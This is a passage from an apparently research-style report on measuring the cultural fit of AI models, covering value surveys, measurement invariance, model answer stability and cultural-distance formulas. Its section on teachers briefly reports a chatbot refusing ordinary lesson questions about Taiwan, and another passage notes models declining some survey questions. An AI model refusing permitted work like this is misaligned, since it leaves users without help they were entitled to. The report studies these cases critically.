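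Models can write a wider range of replies than they give by default. When Zhang and colleagues drew four separate replies to a prompt from a model, the set contained a traditional reply 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four replies representing diverse values in a single request, this rose to 60%. The narrow default also limits what raters can teach a model, because they can't choose replies they never see.

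Tests with material specific to each country come closer to what a developer needs. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) includes such a test of cultural sensitivity. In a comparison across seven countries, including Spain and Japan, models averaged about 47%, with almost no difference between prompts in English and prompts in the local language. This suggests that weak command of the local languages was not the main problem, since the models should then have done clearly better in English.

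A test-writer unfamiliar with a society can choose the wrong tasks for such a test or misjudge what a good answer looks like. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* let participants choose the situations they thought most revealing of their culture. Singaporeans chose religion and politics more often than the others did, and Chinese participants chose family more often. These differences were only one or two percentage points, but the specific situations people picked within a topic differed more.

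Testing people on tasks can also hide differences in values, since people can reach the same answer for different reasons. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, one because information should be accurate and the other to protect public order. This mostly matters little for measuring misfit, but it becomes a problem if the assistant explains its reasoning or if accuracy and public order favor different answers in the next case.

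### The work users do

Xiao and colleagues measured fit by effort, using interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 30 schoolteachers who often use AI, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. They asked what the teachers had used it for, what went wrong and what they did about it. They use "cultural distance" to mean the gap between an AI tool's default output and what a teacher needs for a particular task. The term comes from research on international business, where it means an index of how far two national cultures differ. Xiao and colleagues keep the idea that cultural difference comes in degrees, but drop the index and its focus on nations.

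They sorted the accounts into three levels of effort. Effort was low if a teacher changed a few words, and medium if the teacher had to prompt repeatedly, rewrite the output or add local knowledge but eventually got something usable. It was high only if several strategies had failed or if a rule left the teacher nothing to try. They excluded generic faults, such as slow responses and hallucinations unrelated to local context. The table shows the number of teachers, out of ten in each place, whose accounts included each kind of case.

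| Task or obstacle | Effort | South Africa | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to parents and students | Low | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Engaging class activities | Low | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Test questions | Middling | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Culturally relevant activities | Middling | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Local languages or traditions missing from training data | High | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Topics or tools blocked by policy | High | 0 | 1 | 1 |

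The same teacher was often at two or three levels, depending on the task. A special education teacher in Taiwan didn't know how to tell parents about their autistic child's transfer, and ChatGPT's advice worked better than she had hoped. Teachers everywhere had trouble with AI-generated test questions. One American found them too easy for high school, and another got algebra for her third graders. A South African English teacher found the AI vague about local culture, so she made her own comparison between Shakespeare and the difficulty of leaving a Zulu marriage.

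Most of the teachers in the seven South African cases at the high level had tried local languages and got nothing usable. That is a failure of language skill, not of values, so most of these cases don't support the idea that distance predicts value misfit, though they appear to. Of the two policy cases, one was a Texas school's ban on AI, which isn't a model's behaviour. In the other, which is a better example of misfit, the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot refused to answer some questions about Taiwan for a Taiwanese primary school teacher, although he shared its language and wanted the answers for a lesson. Clear cases of value misfit are rare in these interviews, and the study was not designed to compare places, so the counts can't show whether distance matters.

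Unlike the other measures, effort has a natural unit. Minutes or extra prompts mean much the same in Pretoria and Taipei, and a developer could count rephrased requests in its logs. But effort is a poor measure for people who give up, because in a log, a user who abandons a task after one bad reply looks the same as one who got what they wanted. Xiao and colleagues note that their teachers were unusually persistent, so other people would probably give up sooner.

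They also argue that testers can spot the worst cases in advance from three warning signs: a language with little digital text, knowledge that nobody has put online, and a topic that a product's filters block. Testers can check for these without a survey of values, which challenges the idea that a distance index adds something to simpler facts about a country.

### Do a model's survey answers mean anything?

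Forecasts will probably rely on survey comparisons, because these cover the most countries. How useful the comparisons are depends on whether a model's answers are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models that were leading at the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with a number instead of the option's text.

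With all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. A change of format often shifted a model's answers by more than this, so listing the options in a different order could move a model further than the typical difference between countries. This is a strict comparison, however, because national averages are taken over many people and so lie close together, while a model picks one option at a time. On a four-point scale a single step is 0.33, so a model that moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions would shift by 0.114.

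Khan and colleagues used a hiring task to test whether models are steadier when they make decisions than when they answer questionnaires. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, they had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters into 100 pairs with the same content but contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then judged the letters under varying conditions.

Making the models explain themselves before giving a rating had an effect of 0.77 on their preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on power distance. Models also judged letters differently as a hiring manager, a job applicant and a career coach, most of all on long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance. Perhaps not all of this variation is noise, since a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably look for different things in a letter. But these results show that moving from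 questionnaires to tasks doesn't by itself produce stable results.

Khan and colleagues also retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed a ranking when it was forced to favour one country's people over another's, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time, for all 11 countries. A developer whose product forces such choices should worry about the ranking, but it isn't evidence of how the model behaves when it is free to decline. Khan and colleagues accept that surveys of models may give stable results in particular circumstances, and recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

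In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, noise from random seeds and prompt wording exceeded the signal in 49 of 117 cases. This happened on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a larger model is not necessarily more consistent. The question about abortion was the least reliable, and the index of how much people value autonomy in children was the most reliable.

Signal here means the spread between models, so a high ratio of noise to signal shows only that the models are hard to tell apart. Suppose all twelve models rate the justifiability of abortion between 7 and 8 out of 10, with a point of noise each, while national averages run from 2 to 8. The ratio would be far above 1, yet every model would clearly be at the permissive end of the human range. A tester couldn't say which of two models is closer to Sweden, but could still say that both are closer to Sweden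 than to Egypt.

The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were all still on the self-expression side of the map, and their average position was within 0.4 units of where Tao and colleagues had earlier placed a set of GPT models. Tone could move a single model a long way, but on average both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values.

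Refusals are a separate problem. Llama 3.1 8B did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any of 30 wordings of the prompt, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, did not answer the one on national pride. These are among the questions that best separate countries, so a model that doesn't answer them is hard to place on the issues where its position would be most informative. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also add noise. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's wording, that question became the noisiest of the ten.

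They caution that a stable answer need not reflect anything deeper about culture. They also asked everything in English, and suspect that the Western lean comes as much from the short English questionnaire as from the training data. Zhang and colleagues used open-ended replies to everyday prompts instead of a questionnaire, and found the same secular and self-expressive lean in 21 models. Two such different methods are unlikely to share the same artefact, so the lean in English is probably real. It is less certain in other languages. The models' replies leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some models moved towards the traditional and survival side in Hindi.

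## What cross-cultural value surveys can compare

Researchers who find that a model is more secular than Egyptians have compared its answers with the average of answers that interviewers collected years earlier for other purposes. The comparison can be no more reliable than that average. Wightman and colleagues point out that most of this research relies on a handful of surveys from three research programmes, and these programmes questioned very different groups of people.

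### Who answered the questions

The World Values Survey is the largest cross-cultural value survey. Since 1981, its interviewers have used a common questionnaire with national samples in over 90 countries. The European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*, lists seven available waves. A national sample usually has 1,000 to 3,000 adults. The sampling rules in IHSN, a catalogue of household surveys, allowed countries to fill quotas (a set number of young women, for example) instead of drawing people at random, so the samples vary in quality.

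The European Values Study shares a core of questions with the World Values Survey. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* covers 156,658 people from 92 countries and territories. Researchers who want a longer series use the Integrated Values Surveys, which the European Values Study describes as a merger of both projects' data back to 1981. In all of these files, a country's score on a question is its respondents' average answer.

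Hofstede's data are much narrower. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, explain that his questions came from IBM's 1960s staff morale survey, so they were not chosen to cover the main ways cultures differ. He averaged the answers by country and built his dimensions from the differences between the averages. According to *Clusters of cultures*, Hofstede sees the narrow sample as a strength, because people with similar jobs, training and education should differ mainly in nationality. His scores describe countries relative to one another and have no meaning for a single person. The Kogut-Singh index of cultural distance is calculated from these scores.

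Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, started from a theory of ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, and first tested it mostly on schoolteachers and students. In his later questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people, each a sentence or two long, and rate how much each person is like them. The questionnaire has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, and the European Social Survey uses the 21-item version with national samples. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores, so a score shows how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values.

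The surveys' results agree surprisingly well given how different their samples are. Smith and Bond report that country scores on two early dimensions from the World Values Survey correlated at 0.66 on average with Hofstede's individualism scores and a related dimension of Schwartz's. Hofstede surveyed IBM staff, Schwartz surveyed teachers, and the World Values Survey used random samples of adults. These samples are unlikely to share the same sampling errors, so the agreement probably reflects real differences between countries, though those could be mostly differences in wealth.

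### From ten questions to two coordinates

The Inglehart-Welzel map uses ten questions from the World Values Survey. Five place a country between traditional and secular values: how important God is in your life, whether abortion is justifiable, how proud you are of your nationality, whether more respect for authority would be good, and which qualities children should learn at home. The last counts as four separate items, because respondents choose up to five qualities from a list and the map uses independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. The other five questions place the country between survival and self-expression.

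Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, the political scientists who made the map, calculated countries' positions by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for the correlations among many answers. According to KTH, a Swedish university, their two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variance between countries on the ten questions. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) used a simpler method that can be done by hand. For each item, they subtracted the average of all respondents from the country's average and divided the result by the standard deviation. They reversed the sign if a higher number meant a more traditional or survival-oriented answer, then averaged the items on each axis. Here is the calculation of an imaginary country's score on the self-expression axis, using their figures for the world.

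| Question and scale | World average | Standard deviation | Imaginary country | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National goals (3 = free speech and more say for the public, 1 = order and stable prices) | 1.78 | 0.623 | 1.85 | +0.11 |
| Happiness (1 = very happy, 4 = not at all) | 1.89 | 0.727 | 1.90 | −0.01 |
| Homosexuality (1 = never justifiable, 10 = always) | 3.58 | 3.21 | 5.20 | +0.50 |
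| Signing a petition (1 = have done, 3 = would never) | 2.20 | 0.814 | 2.00 | +0.25 |
| Trust (1 = most people can be trusted, 2 = need to be careful) | 1.72 | 0.447 | 1.60 | +0.27 |

The contributions average 0.22, so the country leans slightly towards self-expression. Nearly half of that comes from the question about homosexuality. Another country could have the same average because of its answers about trust and happiness alone.

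In nine of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, at least one survey item had too few answers in some wave. The gaps were mostly on politically or morally sensitive questions. Egypt is missing the items on God, abortion and homosexuality, and Iraq is missing five of its 13 items. Countries' positions are therefore least certain in some of the places where a developer would most want to know them.

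Much of a country's position also depends on how rich it is. In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel found that economic factors alone explained 76% of the variance between countries on the self-expression axis. Adding a country's cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe or the Islamic world, raised this only to 79%. On the traditional-secular axis, economic factors explained 33%, cultural zone 56%, and the two together 76%. So a developer who already knows national income will learn little from a culture map about where a country falls on the self-expression axis, but quite a lot about where it falls on the traditional-secular axis.

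### Measurement invariance

None of this arithmetic is of much use if people with the same values answer differently in different countries. Survey researchers usually model an answer as

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the person's position on the underlying value and $\varepsilon$ is whatever else affected that person's answer. The loading $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer responds to the value, and the intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero. Take the petition question as a measure of self-expression, recoded so that 1 means "would never sign", 2 means "might" and 3 means "have signed".

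Configural invariance, the weakest form, requires the same questions to group together in every country. It fails if signing petitions correlates with trust and tolerance in Sweden but with obedience in a country where the ruling party circulates petitions in workplaces.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Suppose a one-unit rise in self-expression raises the answer by 0.4 points in country A and by only 0.1 in country B. Two people in A will then give answers four times as far apart as two people in B whose values differ by the same amount.

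Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Suppose countries A and B have the same average self-expression values and the same loading of 0.4 on the petition question, but petitions are rare in B, so everyone there answers 0.4 points lower than people in A with the same values. An analyst who assumes equal intercepts will wrongly conclude that B is one unit lower in self-expression.

Metric invariance is enough to study how a value relates to age or income within each country. Comparing countries' averages, which is what most people want from a culture map, requires scalar invariance.

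The value scales in common use mostly fail these tests. Wightman and colleagues summarize a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that value scales from the World Values Survey lacked even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, says that when he and Hermann Dülmer had earlier tried to run similar tests, the answers varied so much that the models never converged. Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire does better. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that, in European data, researchers could separate seven values after merging some neighbouring ones, and that these had equal loadings across countries. The intercepts still differed, so even within Europe the averages may not be comparable.

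### The dispute over failed tests

Welzel thinks the tests are at fault. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he complained that scholars throw out a scale for lacking "internal coherence" even when it has strong "external linkages" to what it ought to predict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Non-invariance?*, first published online in 2021, that limited response scales can cause a test to fail. If 95% of a country's people give the lowest possible answer on homosexuality, the answers barely vary, so they can't correlate much with anything. The question's loading will then differ from Sweden's even if everyone in both countries understood it the same way. On this view, a failed test often reflects only the limits of the response scale, and it does no harm because the scales still predict what theory says they should.

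They also argue that the items in an index don't have to correlate. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of a survey that adds up how much beer, wine and spirits someone drinks, which works even if beer drinkers don't tend to drink wine.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that Welzel and colleagues had not justified treating values like units of alcohol, and had overlooked methods made for short answer scales. They also called the appeal to prediction circular, because testing whether a scale predicts something across countries already assumes that its scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agreed that the usual test can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but did not agree that expected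 correlations should take priority over it. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, answered with a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales are enough to produce non-invariance.

The proof, even if right, shows only that a failed test may be a false alarm. It can't show that any particular one is, so the averages may still not be comparable. The petition example shows that prediction can mislead too. If democracies have more petitions to sign, a scale that includes petitions will correlate with democracy whether or not people's values differ.

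Welzel also argues that errors cancel when researchers average over a whole country. This is true of $\varepsilon$, which is different for each person, but not of $\tau$. If everyone in a country answers 0.4 points low, the average will be 0.4 points low however many people take part.

Few studies have directly measured how much country averages are distorted when a scale fails the invariance test. Bratt did so with data on social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries over 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. He compared simple country averages with scores that allowed for differing loadings and intercepts, and the two were practically indistinguishable. This is reassuring for comparisons of trust within Europe, but it is weaker evidence for other topics and regions, such as attitudes to abortion in Pakistan. Bratt also warns that simple averages can make results look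 more precise than they are, and that a scale can pass the invariance test without being comparable across countries.

The argument has since spread to psychology. *The mismeasure of culture* argues that invariance standards arose from concerns about fairness to individuals when the stakes are high, and rarely suit comparisons between societies. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison, but questions whether correlations with outside indices can replace it.

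Developers can probably rely on large gaps between countries but not small ones. A modest difference in intercepts could easily swap two countries that are adjacent in a ranking, but it would take an enormous one to produce the whole gap between Sweden and Egypt on religion. Many studies of models also compare answers one question at a time. A single question has no other items to test it against, so these studies depend on comparability that they can't check this way.

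### Answering habits, translation and neighbours

Intercepts can differ simply because people use scales differently. In some places respondents tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, and in others they avoid the ends of a scale. Suppose everyone in a country disapproves of homosexuality as strongly as possible, but politely answers 3 out of 10 instead of 1. With the world figures in the table above, this moves the country 0.12 units towards self-expression. That is a large error, since the average country is only 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Smith and Bond note that researchers control statistically for answering style, and that one survey of 56 nations offered only three answer options to limit its effect.

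Translation can change a question even when the translator makes no mistake. English has "quite happy" and "rather happy", and the World Values Survey switched from one to the other between waves 4 and 5. Other languages may have no phrase that falls at the same point between "very" and "not very". *Clusters of cultures* found that questions about family and gender roles differ in meaning even within Europe.

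People also judge themselves against their neighbours. A woman who prays twice a week might call herself "not very religious" in a devout village and "very religious" in Copenhagen. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect, and it can make two countries' averages look more alike than their people's lives are. Schwartz's questionnaire is fairly vulnerable to it, because "how much like you is this person?" invites a comparison. Asking whether someone has signed a petition largely avoids this problem, but the answer again depends on how many petitions there are to sign. A language model has no neighbours, so it is unclear what standard it applies when it answers a question about how religious it is or whom it resembles.

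### Most variation is inside countries

Even when country averages are perfectly comparable, they describe individuals poorly. In Fischer and Schwartz's (2011) analysis of Schwartz's data, cited by Smith and Bond, differences between countries accounted for 6% to 26% of the variation in people's values, depending on the value. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and estimated that about 80% of the variation was within countries. They suggested that professions and social classes might be better units of culture than countries.

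Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) disagree. According to Wightman and colleagues' summary, they argue that nations are powerful cultural units that people organize themselves around, and that nations have a stronger effect than demographic differences within countries or religions shared across borders. These positions are closer than they sound, because nation could explain only 20% of the variation and still explain more than any other single grouping. Some of the disagreement may also come from the survey questions. Hofstede's questions are about work, so a person's job should affect their answers more than it would affect their answer to a question about God.

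Country averages can differ greatly and very reliably even when only a small share of the variation in a value lies between countries. If that share is 15% and the standard deviation across all individuals is 1, the standard deviation between country averages is √0.15, or about 0.39, and the standard deviation among people within a country is √0.85, or about 0.92. A country whose average is 0.39 above the mean of the country averages then differs by about 0.77 from one whose average is 0.39 below it. With 1,200 people in each sample, the standard error of this difference is about 0.04. The difference is about 20 times as large, so a new survey would almost certainly find it again.

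If one person is picked at random from each country, the person from the country with the higher average will have the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries were identical. A developer can therefore be nearly certain that two societies differ on average and still guess wrong about which person scores higher in more than a quarter of such pairs. The cultural fixation index (CFst) measures the share of variation that lies between societies, so it will usually be small.

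Country averages are still useful for predicting other facts about countries. Smith and Bond cite a meta-analysis that found 87 significant country-level effects of individualism, with an average size of 0.46. They warn against applying such results to individuals, an error called the ecological fallacy. Even if richer countries are more secular, richer people within each country may not be. Researchers might therefore be able to predict the average misfit in a country even when they can't predict which users will experience it.

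### How old the answers are

Most current comparisons use wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, with India added in 2023. Its American interviews mostly date from 2017, so anyone who uses them in late 2026 to measure how far a society's values are from American ones is relying on data that is about nine years old.

The University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* says that wave 8 began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, and the European University Institute's guide still lists it as under way. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that interviewers have finished in South Africa. In Europe, the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that the first country started its interviews in December 2025 and the others followed during 2026.

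Whether the delay matters depends on how fast values change. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls countries' positions relative to one another "astoundingly stable", though it adds that populations tend to become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer. Daryani and colleagues tracked 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023, and only four moved less than 0.13 units per decade. Ten moved in a clear direction, six reversed course, and the other 20 had paths too uncertain to classify. An old ranking stays valid if every country moves the same way at the same speed, because the distances between them don't change. The reversals in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe are more of a problem because they can change those distances.

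In September 2026, Daryani and colleagues tested whether models' estimates of a society's values reflect these changes. They prompted four recent models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash) to estimate how people in a given country, sometimes in a given year, would answer the map's ten questions. How accurately a model predicts a society's answers may have little to do with the model's own default values.

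The models estimated countries' current values much more accurately than how those values had changed. When the prompt named only the country, the average error ranged from 0.15 units for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen. Iran had the smallest error, at 0.09, and Thailand the largest, at 0.40, followed by other countries in East and Southeast Asia, including Japan and South Korea. But the estimates were out of date. Claude's estimate for a country was closest, on average, to a survey 7.0 years older than the latest one, and Gemini's to one 4.5 years older. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt hardly helped.

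For the ten countries with a clear direction of change, the models typically reproduced between 45% (Claude) and 68% (Qwen) of the real movement. They also overstated how far the four stable countries had moved. Each of the four models had six reversals to reproduce, and together they reproduced four of the 24. For Zimbabwe, Claude changed direction sharply at the right time but covered only 19% of the real distance.

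### Models that may have seen the results

A model that places Iran within 0.09 units may have been trained on the survey. Wightman and colleagues consider this likely, since the survey has run for decades and its questions and results are public, as are the more recent papers that test models on them. This risk is one reason they used the European Social Survey for their own study of models. Reproducing Iran's results when asked about Iran doesn't show that a model will give an Iranian user suitable advice about a divorce.

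The results on change make it less likely that the models are recalling the survey tables word for word. A model that had memorized the tables should have been able to reproduce Zimbabwe's answers for 2001, 2012 and 2020, including the reversal. The models seem to have something vaguer, perhaps an impression of each country picked up from published maps and other writing about it. Wave 8 will allow a cleaner test, because a model whose training ended before the release can't have seen the new results.

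Some researchers now deliberately train models on the survey, which makes a good score even harder to interpret. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as individual respondents held out of the training data. Agreement with the real respondents rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the models' answers for people from different countries became much more alike. On a measure of how much answers differ between people from different countries, real respondents score 37.9. Every model scored above 17 before the training and below 11 after it. The models had learned to give nearly everyone the most common answer or a safe one in the middle of the response scale.

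## Cultural distance, its formulas and its critics

A cultural distance formula turns survey data, either scores on four dimensions or answers to a couple of hundred questions, into one number for each pair of countries. Which countries count as far from the United States depends on the formula, so a developer's choice of formula can decide which countries get a test team. The formulas also share assumptions that business researchers have argued about since 2001, mostly in the context of companies investing abroad.

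### The Kogut-Singh index

Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh published their index in 1988, in a study of how foreign companies enter the American market: whether they buy a local firm, start a new one or form a joint venture. They used Hofstede's four original dimensions, which are individualism, power distance (the acceptance of unequal power), uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. The distance between countries $j$ and $k$ is

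$$KS_{jk} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(I_{ij}-I_{ik})^2}{V_i}$$

where $I_{ij}$ is country $j$'s score on dimension $i$ and $V_i$ is the variance of that dimension across countries. Dividing by the variance stops a dimension with a wide spread of scores from dominating the total.

Anyone with Hofstede's table can calculate the index in a few minutes, which probably helped it spread. Harzing (2016), in *Should we distance ourselves from the cultural distance concept?*, counted over 1,500 academic citations of the 1988 paper, half of them since 2010.

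Peru, Turkey and France have similar scores on three of the dimensions but differ in individualism, where Peru scores 16, Turkey 37 and France 71. The variance of individualism is about 577. If we treat the small differences on the other dimensions as zero, the index works out as follows.

| Pair | Gap in individualism | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru and Turkey | 21 | 21² / (4 × 577) | 0.191 |
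| Turkey and France | 34 | 34² / (4 × 577) | 0.50 |
| Peru and France | 55 | 55² / (4 × 577) | 1.31 |

The gap between Peru and France is 2.6 times the gap between Peru and Turkey, but the index is almost seven times as large because it is a squared distance. The formula squares the differences but, unlike the formula for ordinary straight-line distance, doesn't then take the square root.

Squared distances break the triangle inequality, a rule of true distances under which a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. On the index, going from Peru to France by way of Turkey adds up to 0.69, about half of the direct 1.31. The same thing happens when all four dimensions are included. South Africa is 2.37 from Slovakia and 2.67 from Sweden, while Slovakia and Sweden are 9.04 apart. The square roots, 1.54, 1.63 and 3.01, put South Africa roughly halfway along a line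 between the other two, but someone reading the squared figures might think it is a close neighbour of two unrelated countries.

This doesn't matter to a developer who only ranks countries by their distance from one population, because taking a square root never changes the order. It matters when someone adds, averages or correlates the index values. If one launch plan covers three countries that are each 2 units from the reference population, and another covers countries at 0, 1 and 5 units, the average distance is 2 in both plans. But the index averages 1 for the first plan and 2.17 for the second, so the second looks more than twice as risky. That would be right if harm grew with the square of the distance, but Kogut and Singh gave no reason to think so. A correlation between the index and misfit has a similar problem, because a few very distant countries get much more influence over the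 result. Among 2,278 pairs of countries, the largest true distance is about 22 times the smallest, while the largest index is about 500 times the smallest.

A square root fixes all this, but the index has another weakness because it uses only country averages. Muthukrishna and colleagues give the example of Brazil and Turkey, which score 38 and 37 on individualism and score similarly on most of Hofstede's other dimensions. Brazilians differ from one another in their beliefs and values much more than Turks do, and no formula can recover that difference from the countries' averages.

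### The cultural fixation index

To keep this information, Muthukrishna and colleagues borrowed a statistic from population genetics. Geneticists use the fixation index, $F_{ST}$, to measure how separate two populations are, based on how common each gene variant is in each. The cultural version, CFst, replaces genes with survey questions and variants with answers.

For a single question, let $H_g$ be the chance that two people drawn at random from the same country give different answers, averaged over the two countries. Let $H_T$ be the same chance for two people drawn from both countries pooled together. Then

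$$CF_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}$$

If 80% of people in country A and 50% in country B answer yes to a yes-or-no question, two randomly chosen people from A give different answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and two from B with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. With samples of equal size, $H_g$ is the average of these, 0.41. In the pooled sample 65% say yes, so $H_T$ is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455. The result is (0.455 − 0.41) / 0.455, or about 0.10, which means that about a tenth of the variation in answers is between the two countries and the rest is within them.

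The result would be 0 if the countries had the same share of yes answers, and 1 if everyone in A said yes and everyone in B said no. Averaging over all the questions gives the overall distance. (The paper also prints a variance formula that divides by the number of groups minus one. With two groups this doubles the answer to 0.20, and it gives 2 in the extreme case, where the index is supposed to stop at 1. Anyone redoing the calculation should use the form above.)

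CFst compares whole distributions. If a question offers the options "agree", "neither" and "disagree", everybody in one country might pick "neither" while people in another split evenly between "agree" and "disagree". The averages would be identical, so any index built on averages would put the two countries at zero distance. Two people in the first country would never differ, and two in the second would differ half the time, so $H_g$, the average across the two countries, is 0.25. In the pooled sample $H_T$ is 0.625, so CFst is 0.6. This seems the better result for an AI developer, because a noncommittal reply might suit the first country and annoy nearly everyone in the second.

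For a yes-or-no question and equal samples, the formula simplifies to

$$CF_{ST} = \frac{(p_A-p_B)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares who say yes and $\bar p$ is their average. So CFst squares differences too. This is why a CFst of 0.6 is not twice a CFst of 0.3. If the average share stays at 50%, a CFst of 0.3 means a gap of 55 percentage points and a CFst of 0.6 means a gap of 77 points, which is only 1.4 times as wide. Muthukrishna and colleagues compare it to a correlation coefficient, where 0.6 isn't twice 0.3 either.

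Like its predecessor, the Kogut-Singh index, CFst violates the triangle inequality, so the same objection applies to both. Suppose 0%, 50% and 100% of people in three countries answer yes to a question. The middle country is 0.33 from each of the others, but those two are 1 apart, which is more than the sum of the two shorter distances.

The denominator makes a gap count for more near the ends of the scale. A difference between 45% and 55% gives a distance of 0.01, while a difference between 0% and 10% gives 0.053. Countries where nearly everyone agrees therefore tend to be far from a country with mixed views like the United States. Of the many measures that Muthukrishna and colleagues compared with distance from the United States, the most strongly correlated (−0.81) was a score for how much people within a country differ in their answers. This correlation is partly a product of the formula,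 but the formula's behavior may be useful here, since a default that is wrong for a uniform society will be wrong for almost everyone in it, and a mixed society will contain some people whom nearly any default suits.

### What the American scale looks like

The published distances use World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people, collected between 2005 and 2014. Before calculating anything, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers that pointed the same way, such as "very important" and "rather important", so that differences in how people answer surveys would not be counted as differences in values. As a result, a country where everyone calls religion very important and one where everyone calls it rather important are at zero distance on that question, even though the difference would matter to a user who asks about marrying outside the faith.

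On the resulting scale, Canada is the nearest country to the United States at 0.026 and Egypt the farthest at 0.234. The order in between doesn't follow the usual division between Western and non-Western countries. Singapore (0.038) is nearer than Great Britain (0.046), Sweden and Japan tie at 0.115, and Norway (0.124) is next to Malaysia (0.125). Colombia (0.102) and Sweden are also at similar distances from the United States, but they are 0.261 apart, which is farther than Egypt is from the United States. A developer who tested in Sweden and found no problems would therefore learn little about Colombia.

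Dropping half the questions at random leaves the scale almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.95 between the old and new distances. This is good evidence that the distances don't depend on a few particular questions. It doesn't show how they would change if the survey covered other subjects, since the remaining questions come from the same questionnaire. The distances also changed by about 0.013, which is enough to reverse the order of many adjacent societies in the middle of the ranking.

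The two main indices agree rather poorly. Across 59 countries, their distances from the United States correlate at only 0.41. If the two sets of distances followed a normal distribution, the indices would share just one or two of the five most distant countries out of forty.

### Guessing where a respondent comes from

Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, instead trained a model to guess which of two countries a person came from based on their survey answers, and used its accuracy as the cultural distance. High accuracy means the two cultures differ, while accuracy no better than chance means the survey answers show no difference between them.

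Their data came from 60 countries in the 2010–2014 wave, with up to 189 questions. For each pair of countries, they took equal numbers of respondents, trained a set of decision trees on three quarters of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in comparisons with the United States averaged 0.955 and ranged from 0.898 to 0.993. The correlation with CFst was 0.76, which is fairly high for such different methods. Even so, with forty countries, two indices with that correlation would share only about three of their five most distant countries, and some countries rank very differently.

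| Country | CFst from the United States (95% interval) | Classifier-based distance |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.038 (0.036–0.041) | Among the nearest |
| New Zealand | 0.053 (0.050–0.058) | Among the nearest |
| Poland | 0.076 (0.074–0.081) | Among the nearest |
| Peru | 0.090 (0.087–0.094) | Among the nearest |
| India | 0.093 (0.091–0.097) | Among the farthest |
| Rwanda | 0.149 (0.145–0.154) | Among the farthest |
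| Egypt | 0.234 (0.228–0.241) | Among the farthest |

Peru and India are indistinguishable on CFst but at opposite ends of the classifier's ranking. A developer choosing the five test countries would probably leave India out if they used CFst and include it if they used the classifier.

Distances from China have the same problem. On CFst, Malaysia (0.156) is closer to China than Sweden (0.186) is, but with the classifier, Sweden is among the countries nearest to China and Malaysia is among the farthest.

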